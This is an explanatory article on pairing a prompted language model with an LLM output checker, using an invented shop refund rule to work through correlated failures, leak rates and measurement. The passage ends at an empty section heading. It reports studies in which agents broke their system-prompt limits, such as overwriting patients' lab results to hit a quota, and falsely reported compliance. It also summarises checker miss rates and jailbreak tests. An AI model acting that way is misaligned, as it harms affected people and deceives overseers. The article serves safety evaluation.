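# When a model's instruction and its output checker fail together

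## How one rule comes to be enforced twice

A company that uses a language model in a product usually writes rules about which topics the model should avoid, what it may offer, and when it should hand over to a person. These rules normally go into the system prompt, text that the model receives before every conversation and that the user does not see. Models sometimes break such rules, so builders often add a checker, a second component that reads the model's output and decides whether to let it through. The checker is usually another language model that also needs a statement of the rule, and the easiest one to use is the sentence already in the system prompt.

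The model and the checker then both enforce the same rule, working from the same text. The checker adds less if both fail in the same conversations.

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, starts from two basic designs. A builder can write the rules into the prompt and ask the model to apply them, or keep them as executable code outside the model. A checker that is a language model fits neither design neatly, because it runs outside the model it checks, as code would, but still has to interpret a rule written in English and can misinterpret it.

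### The refund rule

An online shop might use a chat assistant to answer customers. Staff decide on refunds after seeing the returned goods, and the shop does not want a chatbot to commit it in advance, so it adopts the rule "Never promise a customer a refund." The shop puts this rule text (the words themselves, as distinct from what their author intended) into the prompt of the acting model, which talks to customers. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, and the acting model drafts an answer. Before the customer sees the draft, the shop's software sends it to the checker with the same rule text and asks whether it breaks the rule. If the checker passes the draft, the software sends it to the customer. If not, the software sends a stock reply, asks for a new draft or calls a member of staff.

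Suppose the draft reads "You'll have your money back by Friday." That is a violation, an output that breaks the rule as the shop intended it. If the checker passes it, the checker has made a miss. The system also has a leak, meaning that both layers have failed on the same answer, and the customer receives the promise. Suppose instead that the draft says the returns team will look at the kettle and decide about a refund. If the checker blocks this draft, perhaps because the word "refund" appears, the block is a false alarm.

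A miss and a leak are the same event, but the miss rate is a share of the violations, while the leak rate is a share of all the answers the assistant gives. If a model almost never breaks the rule, few customers would notice even a high miss rate in its checker. The rule text also doesn't specify whether a draft like "I'm sure we'll make this right" counts as a promise, so each model has to interpret it separately.

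Uber runs a production system roughly like this. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes one check on the customer's request before it reaches the agent and another on the agent's response before it reaches the customer. Both checks use a written description of what the agent is for and which requests it should refuse. A code-reading language model drafted the list of permitted requests from the agent's tools, other resources and system prompt, and the team then extended the list by watching live traffic without blocking anything. Although the description wasn't copied from the prompt, it is partly based on it, so a mistake in the prompt could still carry over into the checks.

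### Why builders reuse the text

One attraction of copying the rule is that the acting model and the checker then apply the same standard. If the prompt forbids promising a refund but the checker's instructions forbid discussing one, the checker will block answers that the prompt allows. Staff who investigate a complaint will then find two different rules that the shop thought were the same.

Another reason to use the same rule in the model's instruction and the checker is upkeep. Pal and colleagues list upkeep among the practical problems of giving a checker a description in ordinary language, because the prompts, tools and capabilities of production agents change often and the description has to be updated to match. A team that stores its rule once and has software insert it into both the instruction and the checker needs to edit only one sentence when the policy changes.

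Newer checkers also make it easier to copy a rule from the model's instruction. The older kind is a classifier that learns from thousands of labelled examples. It isn't given the policy behind the labels, and developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two freely downloadable models that instead take a written policy at run time, along with the content to judge under it, and return a verdict with the reasoning behind it. Developers can change the policy without retraining the models. The shop could paste in its six-word rule unchanged. In March 2026, OpenAI also released ready-made safety policies formatted as prompts for these models, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

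OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model reasoning directly from the policy, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. The checker's policy also doesn't have to match the acting model's prompt word for word, but using the same wording for both takes the least work.

### How often models break the rules in their prompts

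A checker is useful because acting models sometimes break their rules. Studies from 2026 report failure rates from zero to nearly 100%, and much of the variation comes from the circumstances surrounding the rule.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models each act as a purchasing bot in a simulated company, with an environmental regulation in the system prompt. The bot had to pick one of five vendors for toner cartridges. The two certified vendors cost nearly twice as much as the cheapest of the others and delivered later. When the prompt stated the regulation as a plain command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models chose a certified vendor every time, in up to 25 trials each. The other two did so in 96% and 83% of trials.

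When the researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, one model, Gemini 3 Flash, fell from 100% compliance to 34%. When they combined a neutrally worded regulation and the same small fine with an employee pleading a deadline, no model complied more than 9% of the time, and ten never complied. They also tried adding a line that ordered the bot to follow all applicable laws whatever the user asked. Under the deadline, this line brought one model back to 100% and left three others at zero.

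Without the added pressure, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model, pooled over every wording and fine. That range needs some care because one of the three wordings said outright that the rule was not mandatory, and a model that then buys the cheap toner has hardly broken anything. The refund rule is a plain command, so the near-perfect scores are the fairer comparison as long as nobody pressures the assistant, but customers with cracked kettles do.

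Besides pressure, a second rule can make an instruction harder to follow. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) generated policies for thirty fictional companies, put them into chatbots' system prompts and compared questions that touch one policy with questions that touch several. When a question touched one policy, five models made errors in 2.4% to 4.2% of answers. When it touched several, nine models made errors in 15.9% to 49.3%. The researchers built the harder questions to expose failures, and they counted withholding too much as an error along with revealing too much, so only some of these errors are violations in the sense used here. Still, of 1,000 hand-labelled cases from deployed chatbots, 47.6% involved more than one policy, and those cases went wrong about three times as often as the rest. The shop would face the same difficulty if it added a rule that the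 assistant must explain customers' legal rights, because a good answer about the kettle would then have to say when the law entitles people to a refund without promising one.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) report much bleaker results in *COMPASS*. They wrote lists of permitted and forbidden topics into the prompts of chatbots for eight simulated organisations. Seven models handled permitted requests correctly more than 95% of the time, but plainly forbidden ones only 13% to 40% of the time. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counted a response to a forbidden request as correct only if the model explicitly refused. A chatbot that avoided the question without giving anything away still failed, so the failure rate is only an upper bound on the rate of violations. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

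*The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) reports 660 to 1,330 instruction violations per model over 600 company queries. A wrong tone or format counts as a violation, and one answer can contain several, so these totals don't show what share of answers had at least one.

Models that can take actions have more ways to break a rule than models that only talk. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, built 40 scenarios in which the system prompt sets ethical or legal limits and the task has a performance target that is hard to reach within them. In one, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial must follow the medical criteria and invite 50 eligible patients a day, but the database holds only 30 eligible patients. One model relabelled 25 ineligible patients as data-entry errors and overwrote their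 lab results. In the 2026 revision of the study, violation rates for twelve models ranged from 0% of runs (Claude Opus 4.7) to 62.8% (Grok 4.20), and nine of the twelve had rates of at least 25%. Li and colleagues warn against reading these as incident rates for real deployments, since every scenario includes an incentive to break the limits.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of where a rule is placed. Its 97 scenarios are set in simulated organisations, and the agent can complete each task only by breaking a rule. The researchers ran twelve open models on two versions of each scenario, one with the rule in the user's instruction and one with the same rule in an internal document that the agent would find and read. (Neither is the system prompt, though the user's instruction is closer to it.) They ran each version with and without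 persistence, meaning instructions to finish the task and up to six automatic reminders whenever the agent stopped early. Software scored the runs by checking whether the agent had touched what the rule protected.

| Where the rule stood | Runs with a violation, no persistence | Runs with a violation, persistence |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

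With persistence on, 98.3% of the document-rule violations came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. In a sample that a language model reviewed, the agent had usually written the rule down before breaking it. Ignorance of the rule therefore does not explain the bottom row. This evidence favours putting a rule in the instructions, but it still leaves about one run in twelve under persistence for a checker to deal with.

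The reviewing model also sorted the agents' final reports from 178 violations, and in 60 of them the agent claimed to have complied. One agent published a status update to more than 6,000 email subscribers without the required sign-off, then listed it as a draft awaiting approval. The rate of false claims varied a good deal by model. Gemma 4 26B reported compliance in 12 of 20 cases and Qwen 3.8 27B in none of 10. The sample contained only cases where the agent broke the rule under persistence and kept it otherwise, so the overall rate of one third is not an estimate for violations in general. Still, if the shop's assistant could issue refunds itself, a checker that read only its closing summary might be relying on a false statement.

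By contrast, Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing bots mentioned the regulation in their stated reasoning in 96% of their violations, often while explaining why to set it aside. A checker that saw the reasoning would have had plenty of evidence.

### The argument for a second layer

The usual justification for adding the checker is that the acting model seldom breaks the rule and the checker seldom misses a violation. A promise of a refund can reach a customer only if both fail on the same answer, and two rare failures should coincide very rarely. Engineers call this general strategy defence in depth, and OpenAI gives it as the reason for surrounding its own trained models with further checks.

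A builder has to find out whether each layer really does fail rarely. The studies above show how much the acting model's performance depends on circumstances, and a checker can do badly too. Liu and colleagues gave a language model the same complete set of policies that the chatbots had in their prompts and asked it to grade 200 responses that people had already labelled. It caught 26.1% of the errors. When the researchers gave the same model a short statement of what each answer should contain and avoid, it caught 69.6%. These were hard cases involving several policies at once, and the short statement already reflected which policies applied and how they fitted together, so the gap is due to much more than wording. The result does suggest that a checker given the full text of the rules can face most of the difficulty the acting model had.

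The justification also needs an often unstated assumption that the two layers fail independently, meaning that knowing the acting model broke the rule in a conversation doesn't help you predict whether the checker will miss the violation. The next section expresses this as a formula. The assumption is doubtful because violations are concentrated in conversations where a deadline, a target or a second rule conflicts with the first. If whatever made the acting model fail also makes the checker fail, the checker will be least reliable where the shop needs it. Something that makes several layers fail at once is called a common cause, and a sentence that both layers must interpret is an obvious candidate.

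Dung and Mai (2026) make the same point about AI safety research as a whole in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if the techniques always fail in the same circumstances. In that case, using all ten is no safer than using one.

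To see which of these pictures is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai then check seven safety techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques are vulnerable to nearly the same conditions: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. All five of the conditions that threaten the first also threaten the other two. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the techniques' common training process and common reliance on work being easier to judge than to produce. Other pairs of techniques overlap much less.

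Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical and, by their own account, exploratory. It covers training methods and expressly sets monitoring aside, so it doesn't measure how often a prompted model and its checker fail together. One of the shared conditions still applies, because a checker also depends on judging being easier than doing. Their advice to people choosing what to research applies too. They argue that a technique that fails more often can deserve priority over a more reliable one if it fails in different situations from the other techniques. For the shop, that could mean preferring a checker with a worse test score if its failures differ from the model's.

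## Calculating what the second layer adds

What the shop cares about is how many promises of a refund reach customers. That rate is the product of two others:

leak rate = violation rate × conditional miss rate

The second factor is the checker's miss rate, called conditional because it counts only violations. The formula holds whether or not the two layers fail independently, but the result can be wrong if a builder uses a number measured on something other than those violations for the second factor.

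Suppose the shop collects 1,000 risky requests from customers pressing for refunds, and the acting model promises a refund in 50 of them. (The shop and all the figures are invented.) The checker catches 90% of violations on a public benchmark, which suggests that 50 × 0.10 = 5 promises would get through. But other models or people wrote the benchmark's violations. If the checker catches only 55% of this model's promises, about 22 get through.

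Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, analyse systems like this, where a primary component does the work and a checker looks for its errors. They use "coverage" for the share of the primary's failures that the checker flags, which is one minus the conditional miss rate. They point out that coverage is undefined until someone specifies a primary or a population of primaries, because the primary determines which errors the checker sees. Changing the primary could in principle move coverage anywhere between 0 and 1, though they think the extremes unlikely. The 90% in the example is the checker's coverage when the primary is whoever wrote the benchmark.

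A better acting model may therefore not mean fewer leaks. Suppose the shop rewrites its prompt and violations fall from 50 to 30, but the checker used to catch all 20 that disappeared. Customers still receive about 22 promises, and the conditional miss rate rises from 45% to about 75%. Popov and Strigini note that a change can even make things worse if it removes an error that the checker detects and introduces one that it can't.

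Improving the checker can also fail to improve the combined system. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested several checkers that decide whether an AI agent's proposed action may run. Adding rules for cloud services to a checker that used fixed rules cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But every panel of three language-model judges that Yang paired it with already caught the actions that the new rules caught, so the combined miss rate did not change.

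### Correlation between the two layers' errors

The conditional miss rate gives the number of leaks without showing how much of it comes from weak layers and how much from overlap between their failures. The usual way to separate the two is to list the same cases for both layers, with a column for each, and write 1 where a layer errs and 0 where it doesn't. The error correlation, φ, is the ordinary correlation between the two columns. It is 0 if the errors are uncorrelated and 1 if the columns are identical. When the layers err on shares p₁ and p₂ of the cases, the share on which both err is

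P(both err) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the value expected if the two layers fail independently. The second is the covariance, which is φ times the product of the two columns' standard deviations (a column of 0s and 1s with mean p has standard deviation √(p(1 − p))). The identity is exact, but Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) warn in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that it holds only when both layers face the same inputs.

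The joint failure rate also has an upper limit, min(p₁, p₂), because the two layers can't fail together more often than the better one fails. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses error rates of 10% and 5% as an example. At those rates, independent errors would coincide on 0.5% of cases and completely overlapping errors on 5%, so the two accuracy figures alone can't rule out a joint failure rate ten times the hoped-for one.

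The same limit explains why φ can't reach 1 when the error rates differ. A φ of 1 needs the columns to match in every row, and if one has 1s in 10% of its rows and the other in 5%, at least 5% of the rows must disagree. The highest possible value, for p₁ ≤ p₂, is

φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

which comes to 0.69 here. For error rates of 1% and 10% it is only 0.30. A φ of 0.30 would look mild, yet for that pair it would mean the better layer never errs alone. Yang therefore reports φ alongside its ratio to the maximum.

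### What counts as an error by the checker

To calculate φ, a builder needs an entry in both columns for every case, but an output checker has no entry for cases where the acting model kept the rule, because there was nothing to miss. Popov and Strigini list four combinations of primary and checker outcomes and exclude one, since the checker by definition can't miss a failure unless the primary has failed.

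If a builder fills the empty rows with 0s, every 1 in the checker's column will be beside a 1 in the model's column. The joint failure rate then equals the checker's own error rate, and φ takes the highest value the two error rates allow, whatever the checker is like. On the shop's numbers, a checker that misses one violation in ten at random would get a φ of 0.31, although nothing about the cases links its failures to the model's.

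Counting false alarms as errors also fills the rows, since every verdict is then right or wrong. But φ then depends on the difference between the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, and it is zero when they are equal. A checker that missed 45% of violations and blocked 45% of acceptable answers would have a φ of 0, but it would still let 22 promises through and hold up hundreds of harmless answers.

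A more useful definition tests the checker separately on every request. Staff could write one rule-breaking draft for each of the 1,000 requests, and the checker's column would record whether it misses that draft. Suppose it misses 10% of these drafts overall, but 45% of those written for the 50 requests on which the acting model broke the rule. The layers then fail together on 2.25% of the requests, and φ is 0.27. Joint failure is four and a half times as common as independence predicts, even though many people would call this correlation weak.

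This φ describes which requests are hard for the checker. It doesn't show how the checker would treat the acting model's own phrasing, in which violations may be easier or harder to detect than in the staff's. A builder who only needs the number of leaks can skip φ and use the conditional miss rate on the model's own violations. φ is better suited to cases where two components judge the same fixed material, as in the experiments of Yang and of Gorbett and colleagues.

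### Why hard cases make separate components fail together

Two layers can fail together even if the people who built them had no contact. The classic demonstration comes from software for uses such as flight control, where engineers hoped to gain reliability by having several teams write the same program separately. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) imagine a population of programmers working from one specification. For each input, they consider the proportion of the resulting programs that would fail on it, which later writers call the input's difficulty.

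Now pick two programs at random, each without regard to the other. On an input of difficulty θ, both fail with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the prediction from independence. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee think unlikely in most applications. They illustrate the point with two similar coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

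Real inputs may differ far more than that. Suppose the acting model and the checker each fail 1% of the time on 90% of requests and 50% of the time on the other 10%. Each has a mean failure rate of 5.9%. If their failures were independent across all requests, both would fail on 0.35% of them. The true figure is 2.5%, about seven times as high, because 85% of the model's violations come from the hard tenth of requests, where the checker misses half of them.

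Eckhardt and Lee's programs are fixed once written, while a language model can answer the same request differently each time. The same algebra still applies, because one can replace a program's definite success or failure on an input with a probability, as Salako and Strigini (2013) note in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*. For the shop, the difficulty of a request is then the chance that this model breaks the rule on it, or that this checker misses the violation.

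The example also shows how a builder can get a misleading catch rate from honest tests. The checker catches 99% of violations on easy requests and 50% on hard ones. The average is 94% if the builder weights those figures by how common each kind of request is, but 57% if they are weighted by where the violations occur. Only the second average predicts leaks. Popov and Strigini derive the correction, a covariance between how often the primary fails on a kind of request and how well the checker covers it. They add that the sign of this covariance is generally unknown, so leaving it out doesn't even give a safe bound.

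On hard requests, a leak becomes more likely if the software responds to each block by asking for a new draft. Alotaibi and Ahmed's identity applies to layers that process the same input in parallel, so it doesn't cover redrafts, which give the pair another chance to fail. On a hard request in the example, a single draft leaks with probability 25%. If the software keeps asking until a draft passes, and each draft is as risky as the last, the probability of a leak rises to 33%. Sending a stock reply after the first block avoids the increase.

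In safety-critical software, the gap between predicted and actual failure rates can span orders of magnitude. Eckhardt and Lee work through a population of programs that each fail on about 2 in 10,000 inputs, with nearly 99% of inputs causing no failures at all. They calculate how many programs a majority vote needs to bring the failure rate below one in a billion. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough, but because some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), wrote that designers could not assume independence and had to assess the actual dependence, which is hard.

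Two layers need not find the same cases difficult, though. Littlewood and Miller generalised the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to programs that teams develop by different methods, so that each program has its own pattern of difficulty:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + covariance of the two difficulties

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two layers can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If the failure rates in the example stay the same but the checker's hard tenth consists of different requests from the model's, both layers fail on only 0.11% of requests, which is below the rate under independence. Salako and Strigini caution that a difference in methods doesn't by itself justify expecting such a result. The result depends on whether the requests that are hard for one layer are easier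 for the other.

They also extend the model to influences that reach both components during development, such as the wording of the specification. Suppose the rule text may be clear to language models, so that each layer fails on a particular borderline request 2% of the time, or ambiguous, so that each fails 40% of the time. If the author can't tell which and the odds are even, each layer fails 21% of the time on average. If the layers share one text, both fail 8.0% of the time. If each has its own text, with the same odds of ambiguity and no link between them, both fail 4.4% of the time. With a text known to be clear, both would fail 0.04% of the time, even if they shared it. In this model, separate wording helps against ambiguity that nobody has found, but removing the ambiguity helps much more. Finding out how often real rule texts behave like this would require measurement.

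A builder who finds correlated failures also cannot conclude that a shared sentence caused them, because they would be correlated if some cases were simply harder than others. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model past its safety training), the average correlation among fifteen pairs of safeguards fell by 71% once they adjusted for how easily an attacker could draw each harmful behaviour out of the undefended model. Their attacker wrote new prompts against each safeguard, so the safeguards in a pair were tested on the same behaviours but not the same prompts, and the percentage may not carry over to a checker reading ordinary conversations.

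### The beta factor and the number of layers

Reliability engineers have long summarised this kind of dependence with the beta factor, the probability that when one channel fails, a common cause takes out the others too. For the shop, suppose some violations have a cause that always defeats the checker as well, and the checker misses the rest at its benchmark rate of 10%. An overall miss rate of 45% then implies a beta factor of 0.39. Of the 50 violations, about 19 have a cause that also defeats the checker, and the checker misses about 3 more by chance. A builder can use the beta factor to estimate the benefit of finding the common cause, since removing it would cut the leaks from 22 to 5 or fewer. However, the calculation requires an assumption about how the checker performs when no common cause is present, which a count of leaks doesn't provide.

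Yang proposes a different summary, the number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the layers' miss rates)

The measure gives the number of independent layers, each failing at the typical rate of the real ones, that would leak as much as the real system does. Two layers with independent errors give exactly 2. Yang applies the measure to checkers that all judge the same actions, but it also works for the shop's two columns of errors. The rates of 5% and 10% have a geometric mean of 7.1%, and both layers fail together on 2.25% of requests, so the builder's two layers are equivalent to n = 1.43 independent ones.

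Complete overlap gives a count above 1 when the layers' miss rates differ. This minimum is ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the miss rates), which is 1.13 for the shop. Yang corrects for this by reporting the minimum and rescaling the count so that 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence. The shop's system scores 0.35 on that scale. Yang's pairs of language-model judges counted as about 1.2 to 1.6 layers, depending on the pair and the scoring.

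By design, the count doesn't measure how good the layers are. Two layers that fail independently, each half the time, count as 2 and leak 25% of cases, while two that fail on the same 5% of cases count as 1 and leak 5%. A builder who chose the system with the higher count would get the one that leaks far more. The count is useful for finding out why a system leaks, but builders should use the leak rate to choose which system to buy.

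### When a less correlated checker is worse

Correlation reduces what a second layer is worth, but the layer still helps as long as it catches anything the first one let through. Its contribution is

violation rate × (1 − conditional miss rate)

At the shop, the checker stops about 27 promises per 1,000 risky requests. That is a little over half of the 45 the benchmark would imply if the two layers failed independently, but still much better than having no checker. Real software has shown the same pattern. Salako and Strigini describe a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson in which pairs of separately written programs failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, but still far less often than a single program failed.

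Switching to a checker whose errors don't correlate with the model's would help the shop only if the new checker is accurate enough. One that misses 30% of violations wherever they occur would leak 15 promises, fewer than the present 22, despite a much worse benchmark score. One that misses 50% would leak 25, leaving the shop worse off even though it had removed the correlation entirely. The break-even point is 45%, the present checker's miss rate on this model's violations. A builder can therefore calculate the limit to Dung and Mai's advice to consider a less reliable technique that fails in different situations.

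Both terms of the identity matter, and a change that shrinks one can enlarge the other. Gorbett and colleagues make this point about choosing a model to oversee another. They found that pairing models from different developers lowered the error correlation but hardly changed how often both accepted the same false claim. In nuclear engineering, *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration* (Samanta and Mitra, 1981) examines operators who repeat a mistake on one component after another. It concludes that in many cases, making each failure less likely and using a different type of system may be better than trying to reduce the dependence between failures.

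## Measuring joint failure in a working system

To measure the conditional miss rate, the builder collects the acting model's own violations and has people confirm that each one breaks the rule as its author meant it. The builder then runs the checker on these violations exactly as it will run for customers, and compares its miss rate on them with its miss rate on violations from other sources. Each step has an easier version that can make the result inaccurate.

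### Collecting the violations

The best source is a log of real conversations in which the checker recorded its verdicts without blocking anything. If the checker was already blocking, the log must include the drafts it stopped, because otherwise the only bad drafts in the log will be the ones the checker missed. A shop that hasn't launched can send the acting model the requests it expects, using the real system prompt. The shop should collect several answers to each request, since the model may make a promise in one draft and not in the next.

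The shop can't rely on a model to choose which answers people check, because they would never see a promise that the model missed. Violations are rare, so this kind of filtering greatly reduces how much people have to read. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used it when comparing automated judges of harmful content with 6,642 human labels. People labelled only the outputs that one judge had already flagged, because reading the rest would have exhausted the labelling budget. That was reasonable for a study mainly concerned with false reports of successful attacks.

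The shop doesn't have to read every draft, though. Suppose the checker blocks 68 of 1,000 drafts, 28 of which contain real promises, and passes the other 932, 22 of which also contain promises. Staff can read all 68 blocked drafts and a random quarter of those that passed. They should find five or six promises in that quarter, and can multiply that number by four to estimate how many the checker missed. This saves about 700 readings but makes the estimate rougher.

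Violations that somebody noticed are a biased sample too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test on 52 real cases in which the company's coding agent, Claude Code, went beyond what its user wanted. In each case, an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label it. It leaves out actions that nobody noticed, and a checker may well overlook the same ones.

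### Labelling against the rule's intent

The people who label the drafts need to know the rule's purpose as well as its text. For the refund rule, the shop might ask them whether a reasonable customer would think it had agreed to pay. Whoever owns the policy should decide once how to label borderline phrases such as "I'm sure we'll make this right" and write the decision down. The labellers shouldn't see the checker's verdicts.

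Labelling actions against the user's intent instead of the text of the request can change the result completely. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on maintenance tasks such as deleting old files. They recorded each proposed action and the verdict of the product's own permission checker, which decides whether an action may go ahead without asking the user. The benchmark specifies which objects each task allows the agent to change, so the labels did not depend on the checkers. Of the 143 actions that exceeded those limits, 132 broke only restrictions that appeared in neither the user's request nor the agent's tool output, such as a requirement that the files belong to the user. Labelling against the written request would have missed all 132.

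The miss rate should count a case even when the checker never saw the restriction, because the user's colleague has still lost the files. Builders can add a second label for whether the draft also breaks the rule as written, to see how many misses come from the wording. Yang and colleagues tested this by adding the missing restrictions to the requests and resubmitting the same actions. The three checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%.

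A language model could label thousands of drafts cheaply, but it may hide the errors the builder is looking for. If the checker itself supplies the labels, every promise it missed counts as acceptable and its measured miss rate is zero. A different model that tends to make the same errors can have a similar effect. Suppose it accepts 18 of the 22 promises that the checker missed, because it interprets the rule the same way, and 3 of the 28 that the checker caught. The shop would then count 4 misses among 29 violations, a rate of 14%, when the true rate is 22 of 50, or 44%.

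*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models used as judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because language models share errors and a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. The paper advises builders to calibrate each pairing of model and judge against known correct answers.

Asking several models to vote gives less information than asking the same number of independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten model judges gave about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the judges' shared mistakes.

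Overly literal reading is a particular worry for a rule like the shop's. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), general language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised judging model, despite instructions to pay attention to scope and negation. Overly literal reading is one of several possible explanations, and the data can't distinguish between them.

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared model and human labels in their study of jailbreaks. One of them reread 618 responses without seeing the automated verdicts. Most were responses on which the grading model had contradicted itself or refused to give a grade. The human reader judged 494 of them harmful, and the grading model had caught only 69% of those. Counting the refusals to grade as harmless would have understated the attack's success rate, because the attack had worked in most of those cases. But substituting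 the human labels raised that rate by at most six percentage points for any safeguard and left the study's main conclusion unchanged. A model's labels can be good enough for a coarse result, but a builder needs human labels to check whether they are.

People make labelling errors too, and wrongly marking even a few acceptable drafts as violations can inflate the measured miss rate. If staff mark 2% of the shop's 950 acceptable drafts as promises, they add 19 false violations. The checker rightly passes them, but each counts as a miss, so the apparent miss rate rises from 44% to 59%. A second person should therefore reread every draft that the first marks as a violation. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for labellers whose error rates are known. However, it assumes that the labellers' errors are unrelated to the checker's among drafts with the same true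 label, and an ambiguous phrase could easily mislead both.

### Running the checker as deployed

The test should use the same checker model, prompt and settings as the live system, and show the checker the same part of the conversation. It should also include the software around the checker, because testing one stage alone can understate the miss rate. Claude Code's checker has a fast first stage that tends to block and a slower second stage that reasons about whatever the first one flagged. On Anthropic's 52 real cases, the first stage alone missed 6.6%, while the two together missed 17%. The second stage is meant to reduce false alarms, which it cut from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it also releases some actions that the first stage had correctly blocked.

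The software also needs a rule for cases where the checker gives no verdict. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checker model with a stronger one, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. The new model hadn't judged the actions any better. It had refused every one of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False alarms on 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134. For this reason the builder should always record false alarms alongside misses. (A later section covers how to count drafts that the software passes to staff.)

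One run per violation isn't enough. Yang and colleagues ran the same checker model three times on the same 24 actions under the original requests, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, or 42% to 67%. Averaging repeated runs reduces this noise but doesn't make up for having only 24 actions.

### Comparing with violations from elsewhere

Several tests of Claude Code's checker have used violations from different sources. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports two. In one, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. In the other, researchers planted dangerous commands in permission prompts shown to paid testers, and later gave the checker the same commands.

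| Source of the violations | Share missed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after Anthropic had strengthened the checker | 7% | Anthropic |
| 1,053 trials with planted commands | 11% | Anthropic |
| 52 of the agent's own actions that went too far | 17% | Anthropic |
| 24 of the agent's own out-of-scope actions, on deliberately vague tasks | 54% | Yang and colleagues |

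The two highest rates are for the agent's own behaviour. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" and warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. The table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tests used different versions of the checker and the violations differ in kind as well as in origin. Leaking data to a stranger's server may be easier to recognise than deleting one branch too many, regardless of who does it.

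The shop can make a cleaner comparison by keeping the requests the same. It takes the 50 requests on which the acting model promised a refund, asks staff to write their own rule-breaking answer to each, and runs the checker on both sets of answers. If the checker misses 45% of each set, something about these requests makes it fail regardless of who answers them. If it misses 45% of the model's promises but only 10% of the staff's, something in the way the model phrases a promise makes it fail.

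### How many violations are enough

A checker with a true miss rate of 6% would still catch all 50 violations about one time in twenty, since 0.94⁵⁰ is roughly 0.045. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule for complications they have not yet seen. If an event hasn't happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. With no misses in 50 violations, the limit is 6%. Lowering it to 1% would take 300 violations with no misses, or 6,000 risky requests at the shop's rate of 50 violations per 1,000.

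Estimates from small samples are just as imprecise when there are misses. If the checker misses 22 of 50 violations, the 95% interval runs from about 31% to 58%. This interval excludes the 10% suggested by the benchmark, but it is too wide to distinguish a checker that misses 40% from one that misses 50%. Anthropic's 17% has an interval of roughly 9% to 30%. An 80% chance of distinguishing a true miss rate of 15% from a benchmark rate of 10% would require more than 300 violations, even if the benchmark rate were known exactly.

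These calculations treat violations as independent. The shop learns much less from ten promises in one long conversation than from ten promises to ten customers, because whatever made the checker miss one violation will probably make it miss the next. Yang and colleagues recorded 84 out-of-scope actions by one agent, Codex, and these came from about 58 requests. When violations cluster like this, it is safer to base the interval on the number of conversations.

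A builder may also find no violations to test the checker on. When Yang and colleagues reran their tasks with the missing restrictions spelled out, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 128 runs each, so the checkers' miss rates couldn't be measured. The rule of three still gives an upper limit of about 2.3% on how often each agent breaks the rules in such runs. The leak rate can't be higher than that, even if the checker catches nothing.

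### An experiment with seven safeguards

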